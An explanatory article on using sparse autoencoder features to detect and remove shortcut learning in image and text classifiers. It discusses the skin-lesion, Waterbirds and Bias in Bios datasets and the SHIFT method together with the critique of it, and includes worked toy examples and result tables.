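# Sparse autoencoder features as a concept set for finding shortcuts in classifiers

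## Shortcuts, predefined concept lists and sparse autoencoders

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant", or assign a biography to an occupation. Developers usually build one by showing a neural network many labelled examples and adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach its answers. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues mention a model for finding bone fractures in CT scans that used safety blankets as evidence of a fracture, because the hospital gave those blankets to patients staying there.

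A shortcut is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data and that the classifier uses, even though it is not the intended basis for the decision. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses "spurious correlation" for a link in a dataset between the label and a property irrelevant to the task, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Whether a property is irrelevant depends on the task. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chinese characters on a box, which are a poor reason to call it a carton but a good reason to guess where the photograph was taken.

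### A shortcut that the test set could not reveal

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on photographs of skin lesions from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). An elliptical coloured patch appeared near the lesion in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. On benign test images with a patch, the network was right 99.9% of the time.

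The researchers then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, placing them to avoid the lesions. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the network catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191, so the network missed about 250 more of the 361 cancers. (The paper gives the loss as 69.5% of the cancers initially classified correctly, but its own sensitivities make that 69.5% of all the images, and 78% of the initially correct ones.) Filling the same regions with artificial skin caused no comparable drop, so the patch itself was responsible, not the loss of whatever it covered. The network relied only partly on the patches, since painting them out of benign images changed the classification to malignant in only 21.1% of those images.

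Ordinary testing could not have exposed this. The test images were a random fifth of the same archive, so a patch indicated a benign label there too, and using it improved accuracy. The researchers also trained a second network on images with the patches removed. On the unaltered test set, the two networks performed about equally well, and their predicted probabilities correlated at 0.96. On images of cancers with an inserted patch, sensitivity was 0.191 for the first network and 0.512 for the second. High accuracy on data like the training data is evidence that a classifier has found predictive features, but those features can include shortcuts.

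A network may rely on the patch even when the lesion is also in the picture because, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, training tends to favour properties that are simpler to learn, or less noisy, than the intended one. A bright ellipse is presumably easier to detect than an irregular border.

### Three datasets and one measure

Much of the evidence on sparse autoencoders and shortcuts comes from three datasets in which researchers already know what the shortcut is.

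Waterbirds is the most artificial of these datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. The test set splits each kind evenly between water and land backgrounds.

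Pairing two classes with two backgrounds gives four groups. For each group g, one counts the test images that the classifier gets right and divides by the number of test images in the group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four results:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct in g / total in g)

With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The table shows how average accuracy can be high when accuracy on one group is low. Its group sizes are calculated from the 4,795 training images, the 95% rule and the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracies are hypothetical, chosen to reproduce the two published figures.

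| Group | Training images (approx.) | Share | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,491 | 72.8% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,064 | 22.2% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |

Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training set, which here gives 97.3%. Errors on two fifths of the waterbirds on land lower that average by about half a point. But the measure requires a background label for every test image, and a good score over these four groups does not show what the classifier does with unlabelled properties.

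The skin-lesion data come in several versions. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 archive images, with coloured patches on about half of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones. Later work mostly calls these patches bandages, though they are also called band-aids or calibration charts. Kuhn and colleagues drew 2,000 training images per class. Bandages appear on 1,000 of the benign images and 10 (0.5%) of the malignant ones, and those 10 are artificial. The worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage.

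No such images occurred naturally, so Kuhn and colleagues made 100 for testing by inserting bandages. The scores need careful reading, partly because each image counts for a full percentage point. Also, the network that Nauta and colleagues trained without patches fell in sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches into the images, perhaps because it had never seen such an object. A low score on this group can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the inserted object as well as a learned shortcut.

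Kuhn and colleagues also found that a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, scored above 90% on the worst group of Waterbirds without any correction. On their ISIC data, the same type of network scored only 51.7%. A correlation in the data therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will learn a shortcut.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the text dataset *Bias in Bios* from 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They inferred gender from the pronouns, removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a subset of this dataset. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can label every training example correctly using gender alone. Their test set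 contains all four groups, male and female professors and male and female nurses, in equal numbers.

### What an audit against a list can find

A concept audit checks which human-understandable properties a classifier's decisions depend on. The auditor usually begins by listing properties to check. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes such a list for skin lesions. It contains clinical signs, such as milia-like cysts and white streaks, and entries marked as spurious: rulers, ink markers, hairs, fingernails, dark corners, and blue or orange band-aids.

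The auditor then has to test each entry. One way is to edit the input, as Nauta and colleagues did with the patches, and see whether the output changes. Another is to examine the model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one input, or for one word-piece of a text or one small square of an image. A linear probe is a formula, fitted on labelled examples, that predicts from this vector whether the property is present. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the classifier uses it. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), linear probes can detect many properties even in networks with random weights. To show that the classifier uses the information, the auditor has to change the activation and check whether the decision changes.

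Suppose every test comes back negative. If L is the list and S the set of the classifier's actual shortcuts, the audit could at best have found the members of S that are also in L. An empty result is compatible with any number of shortcuts outside L. (It is also compatible with a shortcut inside L that the test was too weak to detect, but that problem has a remedy: better tests of the same entry.)

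Such gaps occur in practice. Nauta and colleagues set out to study coloured patches. While checking that their image editing was harmless, they noticed a few images in which painting over ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer, a possible second bias they had not been looking for. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for training image classifiers, had been widely used for years before researchers noticed that Chinese watermarks are associated with its "carton" class.

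In a subtler example from text, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies in their dataset, which amounts to removing every item on a sensible list of gender cues. The gap between how often the classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation shrank, but it still correlated with the occupation's gender balance. For their neural network, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Other words in the biographies evidently carried the same information.

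Marks and colleagues object that the older fine-grained methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". The alternative is to learn the directions from the model and name them later. Class-wise neural PCA is an early large-scale example, now mainly of historical interest. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applied it to ImageNet one class at a time.

For the hummingbird class, they took the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer for each training image and multiplied each number by its weight in the hummingbird score. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions, called components, along which the data vary most. The class score is exactly a constant plus one contribution per component. From the 128 components with the most variance, they kept the ten whose computer-generated illustrations the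 network classified as a hummingbird with the most confidence. A person looked at each illustration together with the five training images that scored highest on that component. The second component showed bird feeders, and several ImageNet models label photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds. Screening all classes took about 13 hours and produced 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

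Principal component analysis can find bird feeders without anyone having to think of them in advance. But it yields at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and it forces them to be perpendicular. There is reason to think that networks don't keep to these limits. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Shi and colleagues review, a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Recovering those properties would take a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input.

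### Building a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a concept set. It takes an activation x from the model under study and is trained to rebuild x from a few learned directions, while the model itself stays fixed.

The encoder comes first. For each of n directions it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and passes the result through a function that sets low values to zero. What comes out is the strength f_i(x), which is zero for most i on any given input. The decoder then multiplies each direction v_i by its strength and adds everything up, along with a fixed offset b. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the residual:

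x = b + Σ f_i(x) v_i + residual

A feature is one direction together with its strengths, the dictionary is the full set of directions, and n is the dictionary's width. Marks and colleagues used a width 64 times the length of the activation. The size and content of the residual matter a lot for finding shortcuts.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over many activations to make the squared length of the residual small. That goal alone is not enough, because a dictionary with two features for each number in x, one for the positive direction and one for the negative, would rebuild every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. So training also has to limit how many features are active at once. The average number of features active per activation is called L0.

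The original method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖residual‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

A larger λ makes the strengths sparser and the reconstruction worse. The directions have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny. Ahsan and colleagues used this plain version on the second-to-last layer of their image classifiers.

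A toy example shows what the penalty does. Take activations of three numbers and a dictionary of four features, one more than three perpendicular directions would allow. Suppose that a person, after looking at the images on which each feature is strongest, has given them names:

- v₁ = (1, 0, 0), water in the background
- v₂ = (0, 1, 0), a hooked bill
- v₃ = (0, 0, 1), webbed feet
- v₄ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), tree trunks

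Let b = (1, 1, 1) and the activation x = (4, 1.2, 3). The encoder subtracts b, leaving (3, 0.2, 2), and measures how far this vector extends along each direction. The results are 3, 0.2, 2 and −1.64. The encoder then sets negative values to zero, so the value for tree trunks becomes 0.

With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the best strengths are smaller than these measurements. For a single feature whose measurement is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The strengths become 2.5, 0, 1.5 and 0, and the residual is (0.5, 0.2, 0.5). The penalty removes the weak bill feature, as intended, but it also lowers the strengths of the two features that should remain by 0.5 each. Researchers call this shrinkage, and most later designs try to avoid it.

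Instead of using a penalty, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer sets the sparsity directly by choosing k. With k = 2, the strengths are 3, 0, 2 and 0, and the residual is only (0, 0.2, 0). TopK needs extra measures to prevent features from never firing. Shi and colleagues report that without such measures, up to 90% of the features in a very wide dictionary can stop firing altogether. A fixed k also allows the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs.

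JumpReLU instead gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With thresholds of 0.5, the toy activation comes out the same as under TopK, but another input could have one active feature or four. The training penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it doesn't increase when an active feature fires more strongly.

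Matryoshka SAEs train the dictionary in nested sets. The first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full width. If v₁ and v₂ formed the innermost set here, training would count their error of (0, 0.2, 2) as well as the error of the whole dictionary. Nested training pushes the early features towards broad properties. It also reduces absorption, the failure of a general feature to fire on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. In one test that Shi and colleagues cite, the absorption score fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces, fell by two percentage points.

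The decomposition is useful for an audit because the classifier's score can be split into the same parts. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is a weighted sum of the three numbers in x, with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. The score is then 4.22. With the TopK strengths, the offset contributes 1.2, water 2.4, webbed feet 0.6 and the residual 0.02. Water, which is part of the background, contributes four times as much as webbed feet. If an auditor set the water feature to zero, an operation called ablation, the score would fall to 1.82. Ablation can also be used to remove a shortcut.

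### What "open-ended" promises

People call such a dictionary open-ended, meaning only that nobody names concepts before training and the loss contains no labels. A feature for rulers or bird feeders can therefore appear even if no auditor thought of either. A person or another model still has to name the features afterwards, and someone has to judge whether a given property is a legitimate basis for the decision.

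The dictionary may still be incomplete. Its trainers chose its width, the number of features it contains, and Shi and colleagues distinguish this from the unknown number of properties that the model represents. They cite the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, for the caution that a dictionary of 30 million features would not show that the model has 30 million.

The SAE's features also depend on the activations it was trained on. A property that never occurs in them has no effect on the loss, and a rare one has little. Representing a direction that appears at strength 2 in one activation per thousand can reduce the average squared error by at most 0.004, while representing one that appears at strength 0.1 in half of them can reduce it by 0.005, so training favors the second direction.

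Squared error also doesn't depend on how the classifier uses a direction. In the toy example, TopK discarded 0.2 along the second axis, which hardly mattered because the waterbird score gave that axis a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 10, the discarded piece would have moved the score by 2.0, almost as much as the water did, and an auditor who read only the active features would have missed it. An SAE therefore still gives the auditor a finite list that can miss shortcuts, although an optimisation procedure compiles the list instead of a person.

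## Finding and removing an unintended signal in a text classifier

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, far more than an auditor can read. The auditor needs a way to pick out the few that affect the classifier's decisions, and a way to stop the classifier from using the wrong ones. Marks and colleagues, who built the test with male professors and female nurses, proposed a procedure for both. They call it SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, and it has four steps:

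1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep the features above a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

Most remedies for shortcuts need labelled examples in which the shortcut and the intended property predict different labels, such as biographies of male nurses labelled "nurse". Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where no such examples are available, for instance because each class of inputs comes from a different source. Their training set contains no such examples, so further training on it would never penalise a classifier for using gender.

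### The classifier before correction

The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters and six layers. The model first converts each token (a word or word-piece) into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds the outputs of two components to that vector: an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token on its own. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. (The name has nothing to do with the residual of an SAE.)

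Marks and colleagues built a classifier by averaging a language model's residual stream after the fifth layer over all tokens of a biography, then fitting a weighted sum of these averages to predict the label. They did not change the language model.

On the balanced test set, this classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. If one reads "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time. The four groups are equally large, so a little algebra gives a clearer picture. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then:

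profession accuracy = (a + c) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) / 2

Solving these gives a = 99.3% and c = 24.5%, so the classifier was almost always right on the kinds of people it had seen in training and wrong about three quarters of the time on the others. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on it.

### Estimating each feature's effect

The first step of SHIFT needs a number for how much a feature matters. Marks and colleagues use the indirect effect. Let m be some measurement of the model's output and a the strength of one feature. The general definition compares two inputs:

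IE(m; a; x_clean, x_patch) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" means that the researcher runs the model on x_clean, overwrites a with the value it takes on x_patch, and lets the later layers compute from the altered value. For example, if x_clean is "The teacher" and x_patch is "The teachers", the researcher can measure how far changing a single feature shifts the model's prediction from "is" towards "are".

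Such pairs are only available to someone who already knows which property to vary. For the biographies, the researchers therefore used a version with one input, in which they set the feature to zero:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m is the classifier's loss, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y. A positive effect means removing the feature raises the loss, so the feature was helping the classifier fit the label.

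Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature and every biography. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, count 16 SAEs in the experiment, one on the embedding and three in each of the first five layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of about 524,000, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient is the slope of m with respect to a, and one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features at once.

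The cheapest estimate, attribution patching, takes the slope at the feature's actual value and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the new value:

IE ≈ ∇m(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Integrated gradients drops that assumption. It averages the slope at N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

Marks and colleagues used N = 10. For ablation, a_patch is zero in both formulas.

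An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a feature for female pronouns fires at strength 2 in a nurse's biography, and the classifier's log-odds for "nurse" are twice that strength, or 4. The classifier is then 98% confident and its loss is 0.018. Removing the feature lowers the log-odds to 0 and the confidence to 50%, and raises the loss to 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. Attribution patching underestimates this effect because the loss curve is nearly flat where the classifier is confident. The slope there is −0.036, so the estimate is −0.036 × (0 − 2) = 0.072, about a ninth of the true effect. Integrated gradients with ten points gives 0.774, which is 15% too high, and more points would bring it closer.

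Attribution patching, which takes less compute than integrated gradients, is often accurate in practice. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs from a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did clearly better, so they used integrated gradients for the biographies. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested gradient estimates on four language models. The gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect.

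The estimates can also be badly wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies a small two-layer transformer, attribution patching estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects in three of five training runs. Those effects came from replacing a whole component's output with its average, a much larger change than switching off one feature. Guo and colleagues found that the estimate failed for most features when they raised a feature to five times its highest observed strength.

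Measuring exact effects one feature at a time can still miss important features. If the example had a second feature, for the title "Ms", with the same strength and weight, the log-odds would be 8. Ablating either feature alone would lower them to 4 and raise the loss by only 0.018, while ablating both would raise it by 0.693. A threshold of 0.1 on the single effects would discard both features, although together they account for the whole decision. Integrated gradients avoids this problem when it scales both features down together, which is possible if neither depends on the other. Biographies repeat gender cues many times, so such overlap is likely.

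### Sixty-seven features and a human reader

Marks and colleagues summed each feature's estimated effects over all tokens in a biography, averaged the sums across biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value. The SAE residuals also had estimated effects, but people can't interpret residuals, so SHIFT leaves them in place.

The researchers then inspected the 67 features by hand. For each one, they looked at the tokens whose probability it affected most and the passages on which it fired most strongly in The Pile, a large collection of general text. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. One fired on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another fired on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

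In a separate study, Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen features and 36.0 for the most influential individual neurons. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from a broader sample would probably vary more.

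After ablating the 55 features, the researchers also tried the optional last step of refitting the weighted sum on the same male professors and female nurses, using activations from the ablated model. The table gives all the results on the balanced test set.

| Method | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
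| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 24.4 | 87.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced data with correct profession labels. An auditor who had those labels would train this classifier. SHIFT with retraining matches the oracle's accuracy on profession and comes within three points of it on the worst group.

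The retraining result is the more informative of the two SHIFT rows because gender still predicted the label in the training data. If the ablation had left gender easy to read from the activations, the retrained classifier would have used it again. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly further, to 52.0%.

The skylines replace the person with the balanced labels. For the feature skyline, the researchers ablated the 55 of the 67 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. It matches SHIFT on profession, which Marks and colleagues take as evidence that the human judgements were close to optimal. But any two choices of 55 from 67 share at least 43 features, so the two rows could hardly have differed much. (The skyline's worst-group figure is also hard to interpret. With four equal groups, its other two figures imply a worst group of at least 68.4%, not 62.9%.)

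The random ablations are a weak control for a similar reason. The researchers drew those features from the whole dictionaries, where most features have nothing to do with biographies. Drawing 55 at random from the 67 would have tested the person's judgement more directly.

The neuron skyline is better evidence for using SAE features. It ablates the 55 neurons most responsible for gender accuracy, again chosen with the balanced labels, but reaches only 75.5%. Those neurons also carried information about profession, so ablating them to remove gender information damaged the profession information too.

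Of the methods in the table, the concept bottleneck is the closest to a predefined list. The researchers wrote 20 keywords for the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's activation was to each keyword's, and trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone. The list names what the classifier should use, so whoever writes it doesn't have to anticipate any shortcut. The concept bottleneck did worse than SHIFT on Pythia-70M but better on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, where it reached 86.7% on the worst group. SHIFT reached only 50.0% there because the ablations also damaged the classifier's use of profession. Retraining raised SHIFT to 92.9%, close to the oracle's 93.1%.

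### Whether the task needed a sparse autoencoder

Critics who repeated the Pythia experiment argued that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the SAE on the embedding. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, which is most of the improvement from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave about 84% and 58.5%. Karvonen and colleagues had already published a similar breakdown, with 86% from ablating only the embedding features and 84% from ablating only those in later layers.

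A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a feature at the embedding layer can respond only to which token is present. Switching off the feature for "she" is therefore close to deleting the word.

The critics then deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies themselves and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left of the biased training set. Without an SAE, it scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining. In SHIFT's favour, the 93.7% comes from a classifier on an earlier layer, and deletion gave only 86.5% on the layer that Marks and his co-authors used. But the critics also got 92.7% from another model's embeddings, averaged over the biography, without running any of that model's layers.

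Word deletion doesn't always work this well. It removed little of the link between classifier errors and gender balance in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test on all 28 occupations. The two-occupation test is probably easier because professors and nurses use very different vocabularies. The critics concluded that a method that only found gendered words would pass the two-occupation test, so passing it is little evidence that SHIFT can handle anything subtler.

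### What Marks concedes

Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, accepted the main point in his reply, but he distinguished testing whether a method works as intended from testing whether it beats simpler alternatives. He thinks SHIFT passed the first test, since the ablations could have left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to recover. He agreed that word deletion refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler alternatives on this task.

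He also wrote that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it could fail on the same tasks. He therefore declined to defend SHIFT by claiming that it would keep working on harder tasks where word deletion would fail. He considered the results without embedding features, including those on Gemma, only very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and thought that only tests on other tasks could show whether it does.

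Marks did claim that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, an advantage over deletion, which requires knowing which words to delete. The paper goes further and says that SHIFT works even "without knowing what the signals are ahead of time". Elsewhere, however, Marks has said he is not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He finds the experiment impressive because someone who already knows about the correlation can remove it without any labelled data that isolate gender.

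That narrower reading fits the experiment better, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They chose gender as the shortcut, built a training set around it, and judged the features themselves. A feature for female pronouns is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a profession, so an auditor with no prior suspicion would probably have noticed it too, but the experiment did not include such an auditor. The experiment is good evidence that SAE features can separate a known shortcut from the intended property, but only suggestive evidence that they can help find an unknown one.

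Methods other than SAEs can also search for shortcuts that consist of words or other surface patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated procedure that generates candidate patterns, so nobody has to list them beforehand. It writes each pattern as an executable true-or-false rule about the text, checks it statistically, and tests whether removing the pattern changes the classifier's prediction. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no pattern that the classifier exploited. SAE features would have a clearer advantage where the shortcut is a property of meaning or context that no simple rule captures, but the biographies don't test that.

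### Where the auditor's choices return

SHIFT starts from a list that no auditor wrote, but people make several decisions before it produces a result. One is the threshold. Marks has called the cut-off arbitrary, and lowering it would have given the researchers more features to read, possibly including weaker shortcuts. Karvonen and colleagues, who automated SHIFT to compare SAEs, had to choose the number of features to ablate instead. They found that larger models needed more, and describe the best number as an open problem. (*SAEBench* (2025) later included a version of their test in a general benchmark.)

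On Gemma, Marks and colleagues neither judged nor ablated features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text, because they could not interpret them. These features can have large effects on the output. An auditor who also leaves them out removes only the shortcuts carried by features that people can interpret.

A feature that never fires on the examples used for ranking has an estimated effect of zero, even if the classifier would rely on it heavily on other inputs. Many researchers choose features by how their strengths vary with the label or output, without any intervention. Guo and colleagues found that a linear probe of this kind predicted the right sign for only 17–35% of ablations. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because it read only the last token and many of the features fire only on earlier ones. Still, an auditor who ranks features by correlation may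 spend time on features that the classifier hardly uses.

The researchers interpreted the features on a further dataset, The Pile, which presumably contains male nurses and female professors, although the training set does not. Marks expects that the biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the features, but he grants that the biographies could not rule out an odd alternative, such as a feature that fires on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse. He also expects such alternatives to be harder to rule out for larger models and subtler behaviour.

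Whether a classifier learns a shortcut depends on how it is trained. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose the Gemma layer where the original classifier generalised worst, so that there would be something to correct. That classifier scored 81.9% on gender and 67.7% on profession. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the same model and two occupations, with different settings, and it scored 64% on gender and 86% on profession. They wanted a large change in accuracy, so they removed the profession features, which raised the classifier's accuracy on gender to 83%. The procedure can therefore remove either signal, and gender counts as the shortcut only because people decided that the task is to predict profession.

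That decision is hard to automate. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured its agreement with their own labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they adjusted the instructions, agreement reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss real connections between a feature and a concept. In SHIFT, any profession feature the model misses is ablated along with the shortcuts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) avoids human judgement by using the feature skyline and trying between 1 and 200 features on the balanced set, but this requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without.

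Gender and profession are also easy to tell apart once a feature has a name. Marks has described a case in which he expects the reading step to fail completely. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, another labels them by whether smart humans believe them, and the two agree on every statement that people can check. An auditor would have to decide whether a feature represents truth or human belief, but the passages on which it fires most strongly might look the same either way.

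## Removing shortcuts from image classifiers, with and without naming them

In the biography experiment, a person read 67 features and decided which ones to ablate. Methods for image classifiers mostly use a calculation instead of a person's judgment. Some need images labelled for the shortcut, some need only a short description of it, and a few need neither. Methods that need less from the auditor come closer to finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

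### With labelled examples of the shortcut

Ahsan and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the shortcut and can label a few images for it. They compared the strengths of each SAE feature with a list s, in which the entry for an image is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The comparison is a Pearson correlation, where σ is the standard deviation over the labelled images:

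ρ_i = cov(f_i, s) / (σ(f_i) σ(s))

If half of the images contain the shortcut, this simplifies to:

ρ_i = (mean of f_i with the shortcut − mean of f_i without it) / (2σ(f_i))

They ablated the 1% of features with the highest correlations, rebuilt the activation from the rest, and passed it to the classifier's unchanged final layer. A small sample can be enough to identify these features. Among 100 images, an unrelated feature typically has a correlation of about 0.1 by chance, so a feature strongly correlated with bandages will stand out.

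The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of two alternatives that use the same labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits the final layer on the labelled images, and SUBG trains on equal numbers of images from each group. AlexNet is an older, simpler network than ResNet50.

| Dataset and network | Labels per group | Original (%) | SAE (%) | DFR (%) | SUBG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
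| ISIC, ResNet50 | 25 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 200 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 25 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 200 | 38.6 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 25 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 200 | 67.9 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 25 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 200 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 72.1 |

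The largest gain is on ISIC with ResNet50, where using 25 labels per group raises worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%. Each test group has 100 images, so the standard error is about four points, and chance can't explain a 41-point gain. DFR made the same network worse, presumably because 100 labelled images are too few to determine the 2,048 weights for each class score.

With AlexNet on Waterbirds, the SAE method does worse than both alternatives at every number of labels. It also falls behind on ISIC once AlexNet has 100 labels per group. Its advantage is therefore mostly in using few labels. Methods that use group labels freely do better. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports about 92% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds for two of them, with the same type of network.

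The SAE method can also work with labels from only one class. Using 25 benign lesions with bandages and 25 without, Ahsan and colleagues still reached 74.3% on ISIC with ResNet50. This is useful because DFR and SUBG both need malignant lesions with bandages, which did not occur naturally in the archive. Labelling within a single class also avoids confusing the bandage with the diagnosis, because all the labelled images share the same diagnosis.

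### The plateau and the missing control

For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, Ahsan and colleagues varied the share of features they ablated. Accuracy rose sharply at first and then stayed level until they had ablated more than 70% of the dictionary. They conclude that the method separates the shortcut from the intended properties, and that an auditor doesn't need to tune the percentage.

The plateau suggests that the features the bird decision depends on are among those least correlated with the background. But it would also appear if most of the dictionary had little effect on the decision, which is plausible for a network that only separates two classes. The paper doesn't include a comparison with ablating the same percentage of features at random, which would show how much the ranking contributes.

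A second control would run the method without ablating any features. The method passes a reconstruction to the final layer, so it discards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even when it ablates nothing. This loss could by itself raise or lower worst-group accuracy, but the results table compares the method only with the original network. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) does make this kind of check, comparing a breast-imaging model's predictions from its original activations with those from the reconstructions.

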